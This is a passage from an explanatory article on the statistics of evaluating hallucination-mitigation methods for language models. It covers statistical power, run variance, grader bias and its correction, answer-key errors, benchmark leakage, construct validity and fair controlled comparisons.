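Detecting a gain of 2 points would therefore take about 2,000 questions, even at 10% disagreement. Finding no significant difference on 100 questions is very weak evidence that a method doesn't work. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods for model self-improvement, recommends reporting statistical power whenever a comparison shows no difference.

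Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. With 500 questions and 10% disagreement, an observed gain must be at least about 2.8 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every study that reports a significant gain will overstate it by at least a third.

Detecting a reduction in rare errors requires an especially large test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a fall in harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 prompts per system, with the usual two-sided test and 80% power. The same calculation applies to hallucinations. A paired test could require only about 1,600 prompts, but only if the method removed errors without introducing new ones.

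### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its score varies between runs as well as between samples of questions. These two sources of variance add up:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from repeated answers

Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variance among answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, with a 198-question benchmark, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. An unlimited number of answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

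The benefit is often large. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy needs a difference of 11 points for significance in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Scores on reasoning benchmarks can vary widely between runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds, and varied most on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score on the 30-question test, AIME 2024, by up to 8 points.

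Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. These models are old and small, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. A 30-question test is still imprecise, though, for any model that gets a fair number of questions wrong.

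A good control is to compare two runs of the baseline. *Phantom Gains* uses 20 comparisons of an unchanged model to show how much its results vary by chance. In the worked example, if a second run of the baseline disagreed with the first on 80 questions, most of the 100 disagreements with the modified system could be ordinary variation between runs.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can make scores look steadier. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behavior being tested and can increase the variance from the choice of questions.

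### Small tests

A model that gets 24 of 30 mathematics questions right scores 80%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 94%. One more right answer would raise the score by 3.3 points. If another model took a separate 30-question test, the two scores would have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

The usual formula is also unreliable with only 30 questions, because it assumes that the score follows a bell curve. If the model got all 30 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, implying certainty that the model's true accuracy is 100%.

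In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 100 questions and found that 95% intervals from this formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. For example, if a model answers all 30 questions correctly, every resample is also all correct, so the interval has zero width.

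Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for the accuracy of a single model. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 63% to 90% for 24 right answers out of 30 and 89% to 100% for a perfect score. The Bayesian version, which treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test, gives almost the same ranges.

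For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo's simulations instead favored the Bonett–Price interval, which had better worst-case accuracy, fewer false positives and a much shorter running time. Both papers advise against the ordinary bootstrap for small tests. The choice between these methods makes little difference with 1,000 questions, and with 30 it matters less than getting more questions.

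### Related questions

The formulas so far assume that each question provides independent evidence. That is wrong when several questions concern the same passage, or when a grader checks several claims from the same answer. If each group has m items and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group, the variance increases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

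Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same GSM-Symbolic template. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the design effect is therefore about 7.7, so the 100 questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

In Qiu's experiment, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points for 100 questions from 10 templates, compared with 2.7 points for 100 questions from 100 templates. With 10 templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time.

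A low correlation can matter too if the groups are large. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same repository. The standard deviation was still about 25% higher with 20 tasks from each of two repositories than with 40 random tasks.

Long answers can have the same problem. Suppose a method produces 100 answers with 20 claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2. The 2,000 claims provide about as much information as 420 independent ones, so an interval that treats them all as independent will be less than half as wide as it should be.

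Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which first add up the deviations within each group. For a paired comparison, let D be the difference between the two systems' scores on one item, and let D̄ be the average difference over all n items. Then

clustered SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of D − D̄ within the group)²)

On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error of a single model's score was three times the ordinary one. The increase may be smaller for a paired comparison, since a passage that is hard for both systems lowers both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them.

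This correction is less reliable when there are few groups. When Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with 10. Experiments that reword or alter questions therefore usually benefit more from new original questions than from more variants of the same ones.

### Testing many datasets and settings

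At the usual threshold, a useless method will produce a significant difference in about one test out of 20. If a researcher tries it on ten independent datasets, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance of at least one significant improvement is about 22%. Reporting only the successful dataset would make the method look effective.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version applies that strict threshold only to the smallest p-value. With five tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. The worked example's p-value of 0.046 would fail both corrections if it were the smallest from five datasets, because it would have to be below 0.01.

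Hochlehnert and colleagues retested STILL-3, a model trained with reinforcement learning. It averaged 34.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, compared with 28.7% for its base model. A test that accounts only for variation between runs gives this gain a p-value of about 0.02. But the team compared nine such models with the base model on six datasets, and 54 comparisons would produce two or three p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no model had improved. They concluded that STILL-3 showed no significant improvement, which seems reasonable.

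Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models as simulated survey respondents, which makes 666 pairs. With 100 items per comparison, correcting for all the pairs raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf correction for samples of 30 or more because it loses less power when the comparisons are correlated. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing one main comparison in advance.

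Settings that a researcher tries and discards also count as comparisons. Suppose a method has no effect and each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point. The best of ten independent settings will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average. In one of Arawjo's examples, choosing the highest-scoring of eight prompts on 20 questions led to a suboptimal prompt 43% of the time. Testing the chosen setting on new questions removes the selection bias from its measured gain.

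Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good also increases false positives. *CELEUS* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an evaluator keeps updating a confidence interval and stops when it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the evaluator fixed the number of questions beforehand, whereas the intervals in *CELEUS* remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

### Scores from a language-model grader

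A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a grader's systematic error. If the grader slightly favors one system's style, enough questions will make that preference statistically significant. Arawjo argues that researchers should therefore never run significance tests directly on a language model's grades, even when those grades agree well with people's.

In one demonstration, Arawjo used 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. The averaged grades from six language models differed between topics, and the difference was highly significant (p = 0.0002). Trained human raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Yet the models' agreement with people had a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement, a level researchers conventionally call "substantial".

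Higher agreement doesn't necessarily reduce false positives. In Arawjo's simulations, false positives for ratings on a five-point scale were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, probably because a more consistent grader adds less random noise, which makes a small bias easier to mistake for a real difference. For right-or-wrong grades, higher agreement reduced false positives, but in one simulated case with a kappa of 0.81, the rate was still about 37% instead of 5%.

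The remedy is prediction-powered inference, which combines the model's grades with a smaller random sample of human grades. In its simplest form,

corrected gain = gain according to the grader on all questions + average of (human gain − grader gain) on the human-graded questions

The second term estimates the grader's bias, and the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. The corrected test gave p = 0.31 on the essays. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per system. For a paired comparison, people should grade both systems' answers to the same questions. Researchers must not use those questions to tune the grader.

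The correction can make results much less precise. If people grade n_h of the n questions, and r is the correlation between the human and model results, the combined data are worth about

n_h / (1 − r²(1 − n_h/n))

human-graded questions. With 1,000 questions, 100 human grades and r² = 0.6, this is about 217. In the worked example, z would fall from 2 to about 0.9. If r² were 0.95, the data would be worth about 690 human-graded questions, so a very accurate grader is still useful.

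### Combining results across datasets

A confidence interval from one benchmark applies only to questions of the same kind. Researchers need several datasets to judge whether a gain holds more widely. They can reach opposite conclusions depending on how they combine the results. Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, where positive differences favor Galleon.

| Dataset | Difference | 95% interval |
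| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (5,000 questions) | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (164 questions) | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (2,500 questions) | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three datasets, and by 1.1 points on a plain average. But only Galleon's win on MATH is statistically significant, so Miller argues that a careful analyst would lean toward Galleon.

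The data hardly show that Galleon is better overall. The HumanEval and MGSM results are each compatible with chance, but both favor Dreadnought, and the combined difference is about 2.9 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 5.4. Singling out these two datasets after seeing the results makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

A common way to combine results from several datasets is to weight each one by 1/SE², so more precise results count more. Here, this gives Galleon a 1.3-point advantage, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.5. But this method assumes that the true difference is the same on every dataset, which is hard to believe when one result is clearly positive and two are negative.

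Random-effects averaging allows the true difference to vary. It uses weights of

1/(SE² + τ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between datasets. The usual estimate of τ here is about 3.4 points, and the average becomes −0.8, with an interval of −5.0 to +3.4. For a new dataset of a similar kind, the likely range is about −9 to +7. Three datasets are too few to estimate τ well, so even these ranges are probably too narrow. The most useful summary is therefore the table of separate results, which suggests that Galleon is better at MATH and perhaps worse at the other two.

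The retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues shows similar problems with real models. The table gives the amount that three models trained with reinforcement learning gained over their base model.

| Dataset | STILL-3 | FastCuRL | DeepScaleR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | +6.0 | +7.6 | +8.3 |
| AIME 2025 | +1.7 | +4.7 | +8.0 |
| AMC 2023 | +1.0 | +7.3 | +4.7 |
| MATH500 | +1.7 | +3.0 | +2.9 |
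| Minerva | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| OlympiadBench | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.1 |
| Plain average | +1.9 | +4.5 | +4.6 |

STILL-3 improves on five of six datasets, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. More than half of its total gain comes from the 30 questions of AIME 2024, because a plain average weights them as heavily as the 500 questions of MATH500.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across datasets. But FastCuRL had almost the same average gain, and they rated it lower mainly because it gained less on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is another 30-question test, so this difference is weak evidence that DeepScaleR's training method generalizes better than FastCuRL's.

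Worst-case reporting gives a method's result on its least favorable dataset, which is useful when the method has to work everywhere. For example, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR both gained almost nothing on Minerva, which can't be seen from their averages. Chance exaggerates the worst result, as it does with worst-case drops across question variants, so the result should be reported with a confidence interval and ideally tested again on new questions.

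Before combining error rates, researchers should also check that the datasets use the same denominator.

### Whether the gain is worth having

With enough questions, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, including ones too small to matter. Reporting a relative reduction can also make a small gain look larger. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% prevents one error per 100 questions, as does cutting it from 40% to 39%, but the first is a 50% relative reduction and the second is 2.5%.

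Relative reductions are still useful to someone deciding whether to trust an individual answer. At an error rate of 1%, a user may reasonably rely on the system for some tasks, whereas at 39% they would have to check everything. For the total harm prevented, the absolute reduction matters. If errors cost about the same and the method doesn't change how often the system abstains,

net benefit = number of questions × (reduction in error rate × cost per error − extra cost per question)

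Suppose a company receives 100,000 questions a day, and the method from the worked example reduces errors from 28% of questions to 26%. The method would prevent about 2,000 errors a day, with an interval of roughly 40 to 4,000. If it adds 2 cents of computation per question, it would cost $2,000 a day.

If an average error costs 50 cents to correct, the method saves about $1,000 a day, which is less than it costs. It would need a gain of 4 points to break even, and that is at the top of the interval. If an error costs $50, the expected saving is $100,000 a day and a gain of only 0.04 points would be enough, even though the p-value is the same.

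In the paired results, the modified system corrects 60 errors per 1,000 questions and introduces 40 new ones, some of which may be ordinary variation between runs. At 100,000 questions a day, that is 6,000 errors removed and 4,000 added. If the new errors are more serious or harder to notice, the method could do more harm than good despite its higher accuracy. Someone should read a sample of both the corrected and the new errors before deciding whether to use it.

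## Audits of the benchmarks and their graders

Adding questions to a test doesn't fix a grader that misses hallucinations, an answer key with mistakes, or questions that measure the wrong thing.

### How grader errors distort a comparison

Suppose a model hallucinates in a share r of its answers. Let Se be the share of hallucinations that the grader catches, and Sp the share of sound answers that it passes. The grader flags r·Se of the answers correctly and (1 − r)(1 − Sp) by mistake, so

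observed rate = r·Se + (1 − r)(1 − Sp)

If a grader has a sensitivity (Se) of 0.8 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.9, and a model hallucinates in 200 of 1,000 answers, the grader flags 160 of those answers and 80 of the 800 without hallucinations. The observed rate is therefore 24%, while the true rate is 20%. If a mitigation method lowers the true rate to 15%, the observed rate falls to 20.5%. The measured gain is 3.5 points instead of 5 because grader error multiplies any true difference by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.7 here.

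The direction of the result is still right if the grader's error rates are the same for both systems. That assumption is risky because mitigation methods often change how answers are written. Suppose a method only makes answers look more like the reference answers, and the grader now passes 95% of the sound ones. The true hallucination rate is still 20%, but the observed rate falls from 24% to 20%. The method appears to do better than the one that removed a quarter of the hallucinations, even though it removed none.

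*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests models on legal questions. People judged 28.0% of GPT-4o's answers incorrect, while a language-model grader marked 37.9% incorrect. The grader caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones, sometimes because they lacked detail. Although it agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, a method that only added detail to right answers could have lowered the measured error rate by up to 10.8 points.

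### Correcting the rate with human labels

If people label a random sample of the answers, researchers can estimate Se and Sp and solve for the true rate:

r = (observed rate − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model graders. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the grader must do better than chance, since otherwise Se + Sp − 1 is zero or negative.

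The correction is quite imprecise. Suppose people label 200 answers in the example above and find 40 hallucinations. Even if the grader marks an unlimited number of further answers, the corrected rate is 20% plus or minus about 6 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a slightly narrower interval. Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends, would give plus or minus about 4 points, so it is usually the better choice.

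A worse mistake is to estimate Se and Sp for one system and apply them to another. In the style example, correcting the modified system's 20% with the baseline's Sp of 0.9 gives a rate of about 14%, so the correction increases the false gain from 4 points to almost 6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

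This is an extreme case, because Se + Sp − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. But the shared correction also failed on math questions, where the models were practically tied and the grader's error rates for the two models didn't differ significantly. The correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model and the difference between those rates.

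Some mitigation papers check their graders. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which tests a method for handling conflicting documents, includes a human audit of 200 items that changed a headline hallucination rate from 33.1% to 34.8%. The small shift suggests that this rate is about right, but to support a comparison between systems, an audit has to estimate the shift separately for each one.

### How well automatic graders agree with people

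Some automatic graders only compare wording. ROUGE-L, originally a measure of summary quality, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference. Hallucination researchers often count answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked this rule against the judgements of three people on 200 answers by a Mistral 7B model. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were hallucinations, compared with 74% of those flagged by GPT-4o mini. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

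Length was a large part of the problem. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were true.

ROUGE can also make hallucination detectors look better than they are. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random hallucination gets a higher score than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model that wrote it. On one dataset of Mistral's answers, its AUROC was 0.85 when ROUGE labelled the answers and 0.58 when GPT-4o mini did. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score; relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already scores 0.5 and the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over that.

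That was the worst result. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the six detectors scored higher on average with the new labels. ROUGE also does much better on short answers. In *ListQA* (2026), people labeled 3,313 items from lists written by three models. Their labels agreed with those of a language-model grader with a kappa of 0.79, and with those from a ROUGE threshold with a kappa of 0.74.

Language-model graders are most reliable when they only have to match a short answer to a key. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a person agreed with the grader on 98% to 100% of replies to factual questions, depending on the question type. *HALP* (2026) reports 97% agreement on 200 image-and-text examples. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5's grades matched those of a rule-based program on 99.3% of 70,431 replies to math questions with whole-number answers.

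Agreement is lower when the grader has to check claims against sources. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three graders with two annotators and found agreement between 80% and 95%. For citations in long answers, *FACTUM* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68, close to the 0.71 between its two human assessors.

A grader's agreement with people depends on the task. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a Gemini grader agreed with people on all 200 examples when it only had to distinguish refusals from invented answers, but on 83% when it had to compare answers with a reference. Researchers therefore need to validate a grader on the task they use it for.

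Even 98% agreement may be too low when errors are rare. If a model hallucinates in 2% of its answers and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about half of the flagged answers are false alarms.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared eight existing graders with people who looked up the facts themselves. The researchers also tested their own grader, FactForm, which consults Wikipedia when an answer doesn't match the key. The table shows four of the nine graders, with error rates estimated from 384 answers by older systems. FactForm gives partial credit, so its figures are averages of its scores.

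| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match with the key | 1% | 82% |
| BEM, a trained answer-matching model | 40% | 15% |
| Language model that sees the key | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

The language model's main fault is that it rejects right answers. FactForm rejects fewer of them but accepts more wrong ones, so it isn't clearly better for someone mainly concerned with missed hallucinations.

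Errors like these can reverse a choice between methods. In a pilot study with 141 test answers, Feng and colleagues used exact-match grades to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence, which determines when it abstains. The chosen rules improved the Brier score by 0.239 over the raw confidence under exact-match grading, but worsened it by 0.103 under human grading. At a confidence threshold of 80%, the rules made the model withhold 57 more right answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the rules worsened the human-graded score by only 0.017, which is compatible with chance, so the pilot may have been an unusually bad case.

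When a grader disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong or incomplete. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and checked whether models repeated them. Human reviewers then examined 25 answers that a grader had flagged but the labels marked as free of planted claims. None was a definite false alarm: 22 contained a different error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear.

### Wrong and outdated answer keys

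Answer keys often omit acceptable answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers marked wrong in their dataset are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked right are incorrect. In one example, the grader that was given only the key, which was out of date, gave a correct answer no credit. Outdated keys are particularly unfair to retrieval methods, because a model that finds the current answer gets no credit while its baseline gets credit for the old one.

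Wrong answer keys account for only a small part of the difference between SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified. Of the 3,326 questions Haas and colleagues removed, only 145 were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. Those 145 were 12% of the questions left at that stage, well above Fan and colleagues' estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's answers are probably wrong. But an ambiguous question doesn't always have a wrong key. Earlier steps had also favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and good models tend to be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

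These corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 4.4 points. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers added 1.9 of those points, even though the model's answers did not change. Many mitigation papers report gains of about that size.

Haas and colleagues also graded each reply ten times to find cases that SimpleQA's grader scored inconsistently. Its grades varied for approximate numbers, such as 180 stars per hour when the answer key had 200, and it varied in whether it counted a hedged reply as an attempt. The variation on hedged replies could distort tests of abstention training. If a method produced more hedged replies, whether it appeared to reduce hallucination would depend on how the grader classified them.

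Checking every label by hand is slow, so *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to flag suspicious labels in fact-checking datasets. Five of the researchers then reviewed the flagged cases. This is faster, but it will miss errors that the models share with the labels, such as popular misconceptions.

### Leaked questions

A model that saw the test questions during training may recall the answers instead of working them out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends several precautions, including keeping some questions private and adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to the published files. AI companies can then exclude documents that contain the string from training. A model that reproduces the string has probably seen the files, though one that can't may still have seen the questions elsewhere.

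Another test for leakage is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether accuracy drops. Bean and colleagues mention such a drop on GSM8K and consider leakage the likely cause. But the new questions can also be harder, as they were in GSM-Symbolic, which used larger numbers.

A benchmark can also lose its value without any copying. If researchers keep the methods that score well on a popular benchmark and drop the rest, the remaining methods gradually become specialized to that benchmark.

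Leakage that affects the baseline and the modified system equally does less harm to a comparison, though it leaves less room for improvement. Leakage is more serious if only the modified system has seen the answers, which can happen when its extra training data include test questions or its search tool finds a page that lists the answers. Researchers could test for this by comparing the method's gain on old questions with its gain on new ones. This comparison works even if the new questions are somewhat harder, but it requires many questions. If each set has 1,000 questions and the systems disagree on 10% of them, the two gains would have to differ by about 4 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

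### Benchmarks run by the companies they rank

OpenAI made SimpleQA, and Google made SimpleQA Verified and FACTS. Both companies' models appear in the rankings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on SimpleQA Verified when Google released it. The model also ranked first on OpenAI's original SimpleQA in Google's tests, so Google's revisions don't explain its top rank.

As further safeguards, Haas and colleagues selected hard questions using one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and published the questions and grading code. Outside groups such as Epoch AI can therefore run the benchmark independently. I think these safeguards are fairly good for checking scores, but a company still decides what to test.

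Publishing the questions also makes leakage more likely. Keeping them private avoids this, but outsiders can't check the answer keys. Kaggle holds the private FACTS questions, and Google owns Kaggle, so this protects against leakage better than against a conflict of interest. Google could let an independent group audit a random sample of the private questions, which would address both problems.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they are named after

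Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. To assess it, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmark papers published at six major conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

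These percentages are rough, because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math, but they want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, which suggests that the two types don't measure clearly different abilities. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, and most benchmarks with language-model graders clustered together. A method that improves scores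 on several of these model-graded benchmarks may therefore be benefiting from a preference that the graders share.

This correlation doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because the open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters and larger models tend to be better at both. A mitigation method could improve reasoning without adding knowledge, but a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence that it did.

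Kim and colleagues tested what kinds of model error existing hallucination benchmarks capture. They repeated questions that a model had answered wrongly, using up to 30 paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. On questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, 62% of the errors by two small models were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When one of the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%.

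The mix of error types affects how well a method appears to work, as with the persistent and unstable errors that Ganesh and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods for detecting or mitigating hallucination, including seven detectors that rely on uncertainty estimates. About 30% of the semantic illusions these seven detected were corrected, compared with 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. The seven detectors also gave their highest hallucination scores to replies that openly expressed doubt, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucinations.

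The categories are less clear-cut than their names suggest. For the median semantic illusion, the model answered only about one paraphrase in seven correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly has about a 40% chance of at least one correct guess in ten independent attempts. Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, but lucky guesses could make the rate too low to be one.

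### Rating the benchmarks themselves

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, propose a rating for benchmarks. They collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models and rated 158 benchmarks with the formula

BHI = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × anti-saturation + 0.316 × impact

Discrimination measures how widely the models' scores are spread, and anti-saturation measures how far those scores are from the maximum. Impact measures how many models have scores reported on the benchmark, with more weight for stronger models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ranks first. The original SimpleQA ranks third and GSM8K ranks 140th.

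Calculating this index doesn't require checking any questions, answer keys or grades. Mistakes in the key can even raise it. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect model would score about 90%, and the benchmark would appear to have room for improvement. The corrections behind SimpleQA Verified raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so they would have made the benchmark look less healthy on this index. Impact has a different weakness, because companies choose which scores to report.

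When Zhu and colleagues checked the index, it averaged 0.23 across seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated and 0.61 across five in current use for frontier models. This is decent evidence that the index identifies saturation, which helps when choosing a test for a frontier model, but it doesn't show that highly rated benchmarks are valid. There is also a possible conflict of interest, since the index's backers include a research institute of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

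Bean and colleagues' checklist comes closer to addressing the criticism. It covers testing for leakage, validating automated scoring and analyzing errors, but benchmark developers fill it in themselves. A more useful rating would include an independent estimate of how many answer keys are wrong. If people checked 200 random questions and found six wrong keys, the 95% interval for the share of wrong keys would be about 1% to 6%. They could also estimate Se and Sp by labeling each system's answers to the same questions.

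## Controlled comparisons of mitigation methods

Even with a correct answer key and an unbiased grader, a better score doesn't show what caused the improvement. A mitigation method often changes several things at once, and any of them could have caused the gain. A fair comparison therefore holds the following fixed.

| What to hold fixed | How a difference can produce a false gain |
| --- | --- |
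| Model | A newer model may simply know more |
| Prompt | An added instruction may do the work credited to the method |
| Decoding | Random sampling sometimes picks unlikely words that other decoding avoids |
| Answer length | A shorter answer has fewer places to go wrong |
| Coverage | Declining the hardest questions removes errors without adding knowledge |
| Model calls | The baseline could have used the extra calls to take a vote |
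| Tuning effort | The best of many settings may win by luck or fit only one test |

Answer length and coverage (the share of questions answered) are the hardest variables to hold fixed, because mitigation methods often change them. Suppose each sentence a model writes independently has a 95% chance of being correct. Then 36% of 20-sentence answers will be free of errors, compared with 60% of 10-sentence answers, so a method that only halves answer length will produce far more error-free answers without making individual sentences more accurate. To control for these differences, researchers can ask the baseline for answers of the same length, or set it to decline the same share of questions.

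Comparisons can easily overlook differences in tuning effort. In *HICD*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) present a decoding method that uses labeled right and wrong answers from each dataset to decide which parts of the model to alter. They also choose by experiment how many parts to alter for each dataset. On HellaSwag, which tests picking the right continuation of a passage, the method raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 77.6% to 84.2%. Ordinary decoding had no access to those labels, so part of the gain may come from the labels rather than the method.

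Researchers can also test a sham version of a method, as in medical trials. The sham has the side effects of the real method but lacks the part that is supposed to reduce hallucination. If it does equally well, the usual explanation for the gain is wrong, as happened with a popular method for models that read images.

### Contrastive decoding in image-and-text models

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there, often because those objects tend to appear together in the training data. Contrastive decoding tries to correct this without further training. At each step, it runs the model once on the original input and once on a corrupted version, such as a noisy image, which should make the model rely more on habit. Each run gives every possible next token a score, z, and the method combines the two:

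new score = (1 + α)·z(original) − α·z(corrupted)

Here α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Suppose an image shows a cup but no fork.

| Token | Original score | Corrupted score | New score (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| fork | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The model originally scores "fork" higher than "cup". Corrupting the image lowers the score of "cup" by 2.0 and that of "fork" by only 0.2, so the subtraction puts "cup" ahead. The method works only if corruption lowers the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones.

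The subtraction can also promote an implausible token that scores very low on the corrupted input. To prevent this, most versions add a plausibility cut-off, which discards any token whose original probability is less than β times that of the most likely token. β is often 0.1.

The cut-off can improve results on its own, without the contrast. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether an image contains a cell phone. The model assigns 91.2% to "No", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "Yes", so under random sampling it answers wrongly 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, so "Yes" is discarded and the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, gives the same result with no extra computation.

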